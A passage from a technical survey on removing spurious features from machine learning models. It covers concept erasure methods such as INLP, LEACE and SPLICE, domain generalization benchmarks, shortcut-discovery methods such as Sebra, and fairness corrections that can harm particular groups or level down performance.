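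On a version of MultiNLI with two labels, contradiction or not, the attribute was the presence of a negation word. The classifier ended up guessing at random whenever the attribute was correlated with the label. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was such a correlation.

A common precaution is to stop INLP as soon as task accuracy drops. Kumar and colleagues tested this on artificial text, where the task was to detect a number word and the attribute was sentence length. When the task label and length agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before INLP began, so stopping there left the classifier more dependent on length. Continuing lowered its accuracy to 50%, which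 in this experiment happened even when length and the task label were uncorrelated.

Adversarial training failed the same kind of test. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to a clean MultiNLI classifier, the classifier began to rely on negation words.

A frozen classifier can also fail because projection has moved information into directions the classifier doesn't use. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore retrain the last layer after projection, but accuracy still fell in their experiments. They predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, and used projection to remove the writer's race, which was inferred from dialect. When race and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy went from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad tweets from the other, it went from 84% to 67%. Part of that fall was intended, because the correlation had raised the starting accuracy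 from 76% to 84%. But 67% is also well below the 76% reached without the correlation, which suggests that projection removed real evidence of sentiment too.

### Removing a feature that the task needs

Joshi and colleagues found damage even without a correlation between the label and the feature. They compared two features in MultiNLI. One was an irrelevant "!!" they had added to the ends of some hypotheses. The other was lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. Overlap is a necessary feature. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The actor paid the guard" has less overlap with that premise and doesn't follow from it.

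They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, fine-tuned a language model, and ran INLP on its representations. After each round, they trained new linear classifiers to predict the task label and the feature. After about 300 rounds, overlap became hard to detect and task accuracy dropped sharply on the most affected group, pairs with high overlap but no entailment. Removing the punctuation feature did not significantly change task accuracy.

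They argue that a necessary feature affects the label only in combination with others, so deleting it also destroys those combinations. Deleting hundreds of directions may also have caused some of the general damage that Kumar and colleagues describe. Either way, balancing the data beforehand did not preserve task performance.

### Deleting one direction instead of hundreds

Some later methods delete far less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbors.

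*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. With two values, a method therefore has to remove only the difference between two averages. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the formula

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − average h)

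W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the rescaled data that lies along the rescaled difference between the averages, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the representation less, measured by mean squared distance, than any other linear edit that makes the averages equal.

In the six-person example, LEACE leaves profession coordinates of 0.74, 0.59 and −1.33 for the first three people, and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other three. All six signs are correct, so the frozen classifier still works. But the first gender's average is now zero, even though two of its three members have profession 1. LEACE gets this average by moving people who fit the correlation toward the boundary and the exceptions away from it.

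### When the attribute and the task are correlated

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this distortion is unavoidable. Suppose a two-valued attribute and a two-valued task label are correlated, and an eraser makes the averages for the two attribute values equal. Then either the averages for the two task labels are also equal, which leaves a linear classifier nothing to use, or the attribute still shows among examples with the same task label. In the six-person example, the people with profession 1 now have coordinates of 0.74 and 0.59 for one gender and 1.33 for the other.

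They propose making the averages equal within each task class instead, which deletes only the gender coordinate in the example. This requires examples labeled for both the task and the attribute. They tested the method on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which is used to treat one. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

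| What the classifier detects | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Same, only images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The original linear classifier probably used the tube as a shortcut, so some of the fall from 0.907 to 0.731 is desirable. But the score also fell by 0.078 on images without a tube, where that shortcut can't help, so LEACE had removed linear evidence of the disease itself. The neural network's score fell much less, which means that most of that evidence was still in the representation, in a form that a linear classifier could not use. Erasure within classes preserved more of the disease signal and hid the tube about equally well. Its advantage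 depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity faces, most of them weakly correlated, the average improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, an eraser that deletes the same directions as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. On biographies and toxic comments, SPLICE gave higher accuracy than LEACE as the correlation between task and attribute grew.

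Holstege and colleagues prove that this protection has a limit. If one then trains a new linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights), SPLICE and LEACE lead to exactly the same predictions, because both delete the same directions and only the deleted directions affect what such a classifier can recover. SPLICE therefore helps when the classifier is regularized or frozen.

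Language models are usually frozen in this sense. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from several of them while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, LEACE and SPLICE both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. One step up on a scale of factual maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7, compared with 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE kept the factual signal but increased its effect on the model's predictions, so preserving the covariance did not preserve the model's behavior.

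### How much perfect erasure has to cost

All these erasers leave the attribute open to nonlinear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of the input X a representation Z can retain if it reveals nothing at all about the attribute A. The answer is

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The proof assumes a finite number of possible inputs, each of which belongs to only one value of A.

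Suppose four inputs are equally likely, with x₁ and x₂ in one group and x₃ and x₄ in the other. The inputs carry two bits, and the limit is one bit. An eraser reaches the limit by giving x₁ and x₃ one representation and x₂ and x₄ another. Each representation is then equally likely to come from either group. In general, the paper's method can reach the limit if every group has the same set of input probabilities. It did so in tests on artificial data, while INLP and LEACE left much of the information about the attribute in the representations.

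The bound counts all information equally, whether or not a task needs it. If the label is positive for x₁ and x₄ and negative for the other two, the eraser above merges each positive input with a negative one and loses the label completely. Pairing x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃ would also retain one bit about the input, but it would preserve the label. Nothing in the design of an eraser built without information about the task favors either pairing.

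### Checking for harm to other tasks

Testing the erased representation on tasks that nobody considered when fitting the eraser can reveal such losses. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Medium Is Not the Message* with document embeddings, the vectors that search systems compare to find similar texts. Embeddings often group texts by source or language instead of subject, so the researchers used LEACE to remove that information. On German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, one model then ranked the matching summary first 74.8% of the time, up from 17.8%.

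They then took erasers fitted to remove information about the source from political or legal texts and applied them to unrelated benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Average performance did not fall. This is good evidence that removing a single direction need not damage a representation in general, but weaker evidence about removing necessary features, because a text's source seldom determines its subject. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work on multilingual search in which removing language information with LEACE had mixed results.

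### Inspecting directions before removing them

The methods described so far need labels for the attribute, and nobody examines a direction before the method deletes it. For cases without labels, Fan and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. An expert can then check what each feature responds to.

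*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this approach to correct a classifier. A person reads the text that activates the features the classifier relies on and switches off the features that seem irrelevant to the task. In concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), a person or another model similarly inspects a language model's internal directions and picks out the unwanted ones. The method projects these out throughout fine-tuning so that the language model learns without them.

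An inspector can catch a direction that mixes profession with gender if the examples show the mixture. The inspector also has to know what the task requires. A feature that responds to "not" could seem to reflect only the annotators' habit in MultiNLI, but switching it off would remove information about negation that the model needs.

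## What domain generalization benchmarks show

Removing a shortcut should help most in a new environment, where the shortcut may no longer work. Domain generalization research tests this by training a model on data from several environments, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and measuring its accuracy on another, such as sketches. The model gets no data from the test environment during training, not even unlabeled examples.

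### Ordinary training as the baseline

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares ordinary training with eight specialized methods, including IRM and two domain-adversarial methods, on DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. Each method used the same networks and got 20 random tries at its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and concluded that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best of the specialized methods. It also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They used a larger network than most earlier studies, which probably explains some of that lead.

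Tuning is difficult in domain generalization because the test environment is supposed to be unknown, so it can't be used to choose settings. A common solution is to pick the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Shortcuts still work on that data, so this favors models that use them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its settings.

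Choosing a model is even harder when the labels for the spurious feature are inferred. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a test on images of follicles. With true labels, some corrected models did worse than the uncorrected one, but the model with the best validation score also generalized best. When the labels came from a clustering method, validation scores had no meaningful relationship to test performance.

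Later comparisons have found some larger gains, but no method that is consistently best. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. The table gives average accuracy on a test environment that the networks did not see in training. For the last column, they trained on the test environment to estimate how much room for improvement remains.

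| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial method | Best method | Trained on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

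Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, although the best method gained 8.3 points on motor faults. The method that ranked first on the table's kitchen actions did slightly worse than ordinary training on motor faults. The adversarial method, which uses gradient reversal to hide the environment, beat ordinary training by 0.5 to 4.1 points in all ten of their averages for models trained on several environments.

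Gains can also depend on how much of a pretrained network the method may change. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets when the network stays frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network, with photographs as the unseen environment, their method reached 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that stronger pretraining may account for the large rise in scores in recent years.

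### When the shortcut still works in the test data

Specialized methods may gain so little because they fail to remove shortcuts, or because relying on shortcuts does not hurt performance on the test data. A simple calculation shows how the second can happen.

Suppose that the bird is clear in 80% of images and too blurred to recognize in the rest. Model A ignores the background and guesses when the bird is blurred, so its accuracy is 80% + 10% = 90%. Model B also relies on the bird when it is clear, but uses the background when it is not. If the background fits the label in a share q of the test images, clear and blurred alike, then

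accuracy of B = 0.8 + 0.2q

Model B reaches 99% at q = 0.95, ties with model A at q = 0.5, and falls to 82% at q = 0.1. Model A, which ignores the background, therefore has higher average accuracy than B only if the usual link between bird and background reverses in the test data. A model that follows the background even when the bird is clear has accuracy q, so it is less accurate than A when q is below 0.9.

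Worst-group accuracy gives a different ranking. On images with an unusual background, B gets 80% right and A gets 90%, whatever the value of q. A therefore ranks higher even if q is 0.95 in actual use, where ignoring the background lowers overall accuracy by nine points. Worst-group accuracy can improve when a method removes a shortcut, but it doesn't measure the accuracy lost by ignoring a helpful background.

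On many popular benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better in new environments, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a change of environment reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited leading datasets and found that most show the pattern, which suggests that these datasets cannot test robustness to shortcuts. A benchmark is misspecified in this sense if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data. The audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark collection, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

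Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly noted that in six of the seven datasets in their testbed, DomainBed, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. Only Colored MNIST changes that relation. Most DomainBed results therefore concern changes of style or viewpoint and are weak evidence about whether removing a shortcut helps when the shortcut fails.

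Harmful shortcuts may not be rare in practice, even if the benchmarks are realistic. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy. They found coherent groups of this kind, some of which make up more than half of the test set. A search for exceptions will tend to find some, so the size and coherence of the groups are better evidence than their existence.

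Many of the methods also struggle on data that penalize shortcuts, so poor benchmarks explain only part of their weak results. In *OoD-Bench* (2021), IRM had the best accuracy on Colored MNIST but did not beat ordinary training on celebrity faces or on NICO, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tests the methods on medical data with artificial shortcuts. The specialized methods improved significantly only when the shortcut was extremely strong and reversed at test time, a setting in which ordinary training did worse than chance. Even then, they did far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

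Clean labels may also make ordinary training look safer than it is. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows in theory that how readily ordinary training learns shortcuts depends on both the strength of the spurious correlation and the share of wrong labels. In experiments on Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy in new environments when few labels were wrong, but lower accuracy there when many were wrong.

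There is also some direct evidence of erased signal. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) splits each model's error into components instead of reporting accuracy alone. On Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, making representations invariant across the training hospitals lowered their quality on images from unseen hospitals.

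### Benchmarks that disagree

Benchmarks built around a known shortcut avoid some of these problems, but they often rank methods differently from one another. Bell and colleagues found that the published method that performed best on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a later dataset of objects in settings such as grass, rock and water. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

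They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, and different methods should get different scores. The benchmark should also agree with others that pose a similar problem more than with those that pose a different one. To measure similarity, they calculate

K = log [ P(labels of the worst test group | reweighted model) / P(the same labels | ordinary model) ]

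The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on examples from small groups. A high K means that discouraging use of the shortcut makes the worst group's labels much easier to predict. K is 2.39 for the celebrity faces and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The shortcut is therefore probably not what makes NICO++ hard, which helps explain why success on Waterbirds does not carry over to it.

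ImageNetBG, a dataset of objects and their backgrounds, fails all three criteria. With ordinary training, accuracy across its groups has a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI and a dataset of animals and plants that Bell and colleagues built as a check both meet the first two criteria but not the third. The animal and plant dataset contains a regional correlation that is too hard for a model to exploit.

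The MultiNLI result is less certain than the others. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that K values from image and language networks are not comparable, and only one of the other datasets is text. Still, an improvement on MultiNLI, such as JTT's, is uncertain evidence that a method will handle shortcuts elsewhere.

For a new dataset, they recommend calculating K and using whichever method did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their test, this gave the best result or tied for it on five of eight datasets. But calculating K requires group labels, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut.

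### Two shortcuts at once

Most of these benchmarks label a single shortcut, while real data often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, which has two. The task is to distinguish city cars from country cars. City cars usually appear against a city background next to an object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars usually appear against a rural background next to an animal.

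*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on this dataset. "Familiar accuracy" in the table is accuracy when the combinations are as common as in training. Each gap is how many points accuracy falls when the background, the object or both are unusual for the car.

| Method | Gets shortcut labels for training? | Familiar accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
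|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT | No | 95.8% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Sebra | No | 92.5% | 6.5 | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| Training on known groups | Yes, for both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Learning from Failure narrows the background gap but widens the object gap. Its biased model is likely to learn the background first, so cars against unusual backgrounds get more weight. Most of those cars still appear next to their usual object, which makes the object a better shortcut than before. The training curves also show that an ordinary network learned the background early but learned the object at about the same time as the car, so the order of learning did not separate the object from the core feature.

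The object gaps varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5.1 points for ordinary training and 4.0 for Learning from Failure. Learning from Failure's increase of 7.2 points is therefore only suggestive, and JTT's increase of 2.1 could easily be chance. Learning from Failure was also not worse overall, since its accuracy on cars with both cues unusual was 34.0%, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training.

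The problem also affects methods that rely on edited images, such as pictures with a new background. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data.

Sebra tries to uncover shortcuts one at a time. It trains a network and gives more weight to examples that are already easy for the network. Once the predicted probability of an example's correct label passes a threshold, the method records the example's place in the order and drops it from this stage of training. After the examples with the easiest shortcut are gone, the network has to learn the next feature. Sebra then trains a second model to give similar representations to examples of the same class that the first network learned at different times, because such examples are less likely to share a shortcut.

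Sebra trains without shortcut labels, though its designers used a small labeled validation set to choose its settings. It assumes that examples with fewer spurious features are harder to learn. Mislabeled images are also hard to learn, so Sebra ranks them among the least spurious.

Sebra narrowed both gaps on UrbanCars. On the celebrity faces, where the label was smiling and the spurious attributes were gender and age, it cut the gender gap from 22.7 to 2.2 points but widened the age gap from 2.0 to 6.9.

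### Lost signal or the cost of giving up a shortcut

On UrbanCars, Sebra's familiar accuracy was 5.1 points below that of ordinary training. Some drop is expected because the background and the object help on familiar data. Sebra lost no more than training on known groups, which had labels for both shortcuts and lost 6.0 points, but that method may also have lost some information about the cars.

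The gaps alone can make a method look better than it is, because they shrink when familiar accuracy falls. Subtracting each gap from familiar accuracy gives the accuracy on the unusual cars. When only the object was unusual, ordinary training got 86.4% right and Sebra 84.7%, so Sebra's smaller object gap came entirely from its lower familiar accuracy. Sebra raised accuracy from 82.3% to 86.0% when only the background was unusual, and from 28.4% to 75.2% when both were.

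If all four combinations of usual and unusual cues were equally common, Sebra would get at least 84.6% right and ordinary training at most 74.3%, so giving up some of the shortcuts would be well worth it. But if the cars and their surroundings kept their usual pairing in use, the 5.1-point loss would come from erasing real signal.

Some of the loss may also concern the cars themselves. Kappiyath and colleagues report that Sebra flagged the color and appearance of city cars as spurious, and they present this as discovering an unknown bias. Color may well be a shortcut, but a car's appearance includes the body shape that determines its label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such evaluations generally check whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it uses relevant features instead. One could test this on UrbanCars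 by removing the surroundings and comparing Sebra with a model trained on cars in balanced surroundings. If Sebra did worse on the car alone, it would have lost information that the task needs.

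## What fairness research shows about who loses

When a correction lowers accuracy, the average does not show for whom predictions got worse. Fairness research usually reports results separately for groups, such as women or Black patients, and often finds that the same correction helps some groups and hurts others.

### Removing a feature from a linear model

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy because the core features are too noisy to work alone, like a blurred bird, or because the removal damages them. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that accuracy can fall even when neither is true. In their example, three core features determine both the label y and the spurious feature s exactly:

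y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The training set has a single example, z = (1, 0, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Without s, this is 2z₁, with a sum of 4. With s, it is z₁ + s, with a sum of only 1 + 1 = 2. Writing out s shows what the second model predicts:

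z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The weight on z₂ is now correct, but the weight on z₃ has the wrong sign.

| Person (z₁, z₂, z₃) | True label | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the paper's weights give this result.) If z₂ and z₃ vary independently around zero, removal hurts a group when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

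This happens because the training data contain no information about z₂ or z₃, so any model depends on some assumption about them. For the model without s, the assumption is that they don't matter. For the model with s, it is that they affect the label in the same way as they affect s, which is right for z₂ and wrong for z₃.

### Why balanced data are not enough

Making the spurious feature independent of the label does not solve the problem. In another example from the paper, y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0) with label 0. In both, s is 1, so s does not help predict the label.

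Without s, the minimum-norm solution is z₁, and its squared weights sum to 1. With s, the solution is ⅔z₁ − ⅓z₂ + ⅓s, and its squared weights sum to ⅔. The model uses s because that allows smaller weights, even though s alone predicts nothing. The first test input below comes from Khani and Liang, and the second shows the opposite effect.

| Test input | s | True label | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
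|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −⅓ |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both inputs have the same s and the same label as the first training example, but removing s helps with one and hurts with the other. Khani and Liang prove that, except when the labels are just a multiple of s, the values of s and the label are never enough to determine whether removing s will help, because the effect also depends on the core features.

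### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang found similar effects in small neural networks. They trained one network on 1,000 labeled photographs of celebrities' faces to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. They also gave it a separate input, which they could remove, for whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of faces | With earrings input | Without it | Robust self-training |
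|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Average accuracy fell one point, but accuracy fell 10.9 points for people wearing both and rose 25.8 points for people wearing only earrings.

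In a test on toxic comments, Khani and Liang masked 17 identity terms, and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments, so fewer were wrongly flagged, but fell by 40 points on toxic ones, so more got through. Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic about one identity and not another, which makes the term a necessary feature. They also found that annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic. With labels biased in this way, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy was real signal.

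Their remedy, robust self-training, first trains a model with the spurious feature and uses its predictions to label unlabeled examples. It then trains a new model, without the feature, on the original and newly labeled examples. In the three-feature example, the new model learns the weights (2, 2, −2). It makes the same predictions as the model with s but without using s, so a change in s alone cannot change its predictions. However, its weight on z₃ is still wrong, so the group that s harmed is no better off.

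Self-training did better on the faces than this theory suggests. It recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept most of the improvement for people wearing only earrings. On the comments, it recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

A summary from the Stanford AI Lab gives a remedy for each cause of lost accuracy. It suggests better measurements, such as sharper images, if core features are noisy, and a more precise removal method if removal damages core features. If there is too little training data, it suggests more varied data. In a test with pairs of digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew.

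### Inferring the disadvantaged group from its errors

Khani and Liang chose which feature to remove. Other fairness methods are designed for cases where even the disadvantaged group is unknown, often because the organization has no data on race or gender. These methods infer the group from the examples on which the model's loss is high.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider services such as speech recognition, which make more errors on minority accents. Users who get poor results tend to leave, so the next version is trained on less data from them and serves them even worse.

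Their method, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. The designers don't name any group, but they do choose the size of the smallest group they want to protect. If its share of the data is α, a limit of (1/α − 1)² on the chi-squared divergence from the original data guarantees that the group's average loss is no higher than the quantity being minimized. In practice, the method picks a threshold η and minimizes

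average of [ max(0, loss − η) ]²

Examples with a loss below η have no influence. Above η, influence is proportional to the excess, so if η is 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 1.5.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They surveyed users of systems trained on different mixtures of the two and simulated how the user base would change. Median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority.

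*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) replaces the threshold with a second network, called the adversary. It uses each example's input and label to assign weights that make the main model's loss as large as possible, whereas the adversary in domain-adversarial training predicts a known group. The main model then trains on the weighted data. A simple adversary can only pick out broad regions of the data, so the adversary's design determines how small a disadvantaged group the method can find.

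### When high loss does not mean disadvantage

Wrong labels also produce high losses, so these methods share a weakness with Just Train Twice. Suppose η is 1, a minority group makes up 5% of the data with a loss of 1.2 per example, 2% of examples are mislabeled with a loss of 3 each, and all other examples have losses below 1. The minority group's total weight is 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the mislabeled examples' total weight is 2 × 2 = 4, so the mislabeled examples get 80% of the training weight. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

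*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) tested a method that collects a model's errors. The method still found the true minority examples, but as label noise increased, mislabeled majority examples outnumbered them and worst-group accuracy fell sharply. A loss function that resists label noise does not fix this, the paper explains, because the model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels.

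The adversarial version has the same weakness, according to *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024). That paper's remedy spreads each example's weight over examples with similar gradients in the network's last layer. This reduces the weight on isolated labeling errors but not on coherent groups. It won't help if annotators mislabel a whole type of example in the same way.

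A similar problem arises when a group that does well on average includes people whose cases are hard to predict. If there are as many of these people as there are in the smallest protected group, distributionally robust optimization may focus on them and improve results for a group that was already well served. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the inferred minority may not be the group that has suffered discrimination.

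Inference can still find real disadvantage. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined a system that scored students for possible misuse of college grants. The system gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those living near their parents. A clustering method without demographic data found a cluster of students who were more often in vocational education and lived close to their parents. Aggregate statistics confirmed that this cluster matched the known disadvantage of students with a non-European migration background. But the cluster largely reflected the scoring rules, and linking it to migration background required demographic data.

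### Choosing the wrong groups

Even a correctly measured gap between two groups can be a poor guide to fixing it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) begins with a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. The model had learned to use chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in one sex than the other.

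They recreated this situation with digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments. A shortcut attribute, such as a pacemaker in the X-rays, matched the label in 95% of one group's training examples and 80% of the other's. The attribute was unrelated to the label in the test data. They then trained 306 models using four correction methods and many ways of dividing the data. The table gives averages for two of the methods, training on the worst group and resampling the groups equally.

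| Groups given to the method | Accuracy for the worse-served group | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut attribute, label and the two groups | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping by the attribute that showed the gap, the obvious choice, did no better than grouping at random. The small drop compared with no correction is within the variation between runs, but across all four methods this grouping lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

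With resampling, balancing the two groups left the shortcut as strong as before because they were already the same size. Balancing the combinations of shortcut and label removes the link between them but creates a weaker one between label and group membership. Balancing the combinations of shortcut, label and group removes both links. Alloula and colleagues measured how closely each grouping could make the training data match the unbiased test data, and found that a closer match correlated strongly with better performance.

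With the best groupings, the two methods in the table still beat ordinary training when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, although accuracy declined. But the researchers had built the shortcut themselves and knew which attribute to group by. Someone with a real dataset may see only the gap, and Alloula and colleagues advise investigating its cause before correcting for it.

### Closing the gap from above

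A method can also close a gap by making results worse for the better-served group, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call levelling down. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Designers can lower the threshold for calling Black patients high-risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the designers can close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk, which finds no additional cancer in anyone.

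Most fairness measures allow this because they require equal rates without specifying the rate. If a system finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in the other, it can satisfy the measure by finding 90%, 80% or 70% in both. Designers then usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. This usually means changing the decisions the model is least sure about in both groups, in opposite directions, because those changes reduce accuracy the least.

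Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, and in both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the advantaged group did worse. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. These losses don't show up in reports that give only the size of the gap. They propose instead setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, so that a system has to improve results for the groups below it.

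Results differ for tabular data about people, such as credit records. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to 32 tasks, which gave 256 comparisons with an uncorrected model. The table shows the number of statistically significant changes.

| Measure | Group | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share receiving the favorable decision | Privileged | 19 | 133 |
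| Share receiving the favorable decision | Unprivileged | 164 | 8 |
| Share of qualified people receiving it | Privileged | 19 | 130 |
| Share of qualified people receiving it | Unprivileged | 142 | 11 |

They call this a zero-sum pattern, unlike the one in the vision and language studies, where groups lost and none gained. They suggest that large vision models meet the fairness requirement on the training data but not on new data.

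But the gains and losses did not always balance. Reweighting the data lowered the rate for qualified privileged people by 5.8 points on average and raised it for qualified unprivileged people by 5.5. Adversarial training lowered the overall share of favorable decisions by 2.6 points for privileged groups and raised it by only 0.6 for unprivileged ones.

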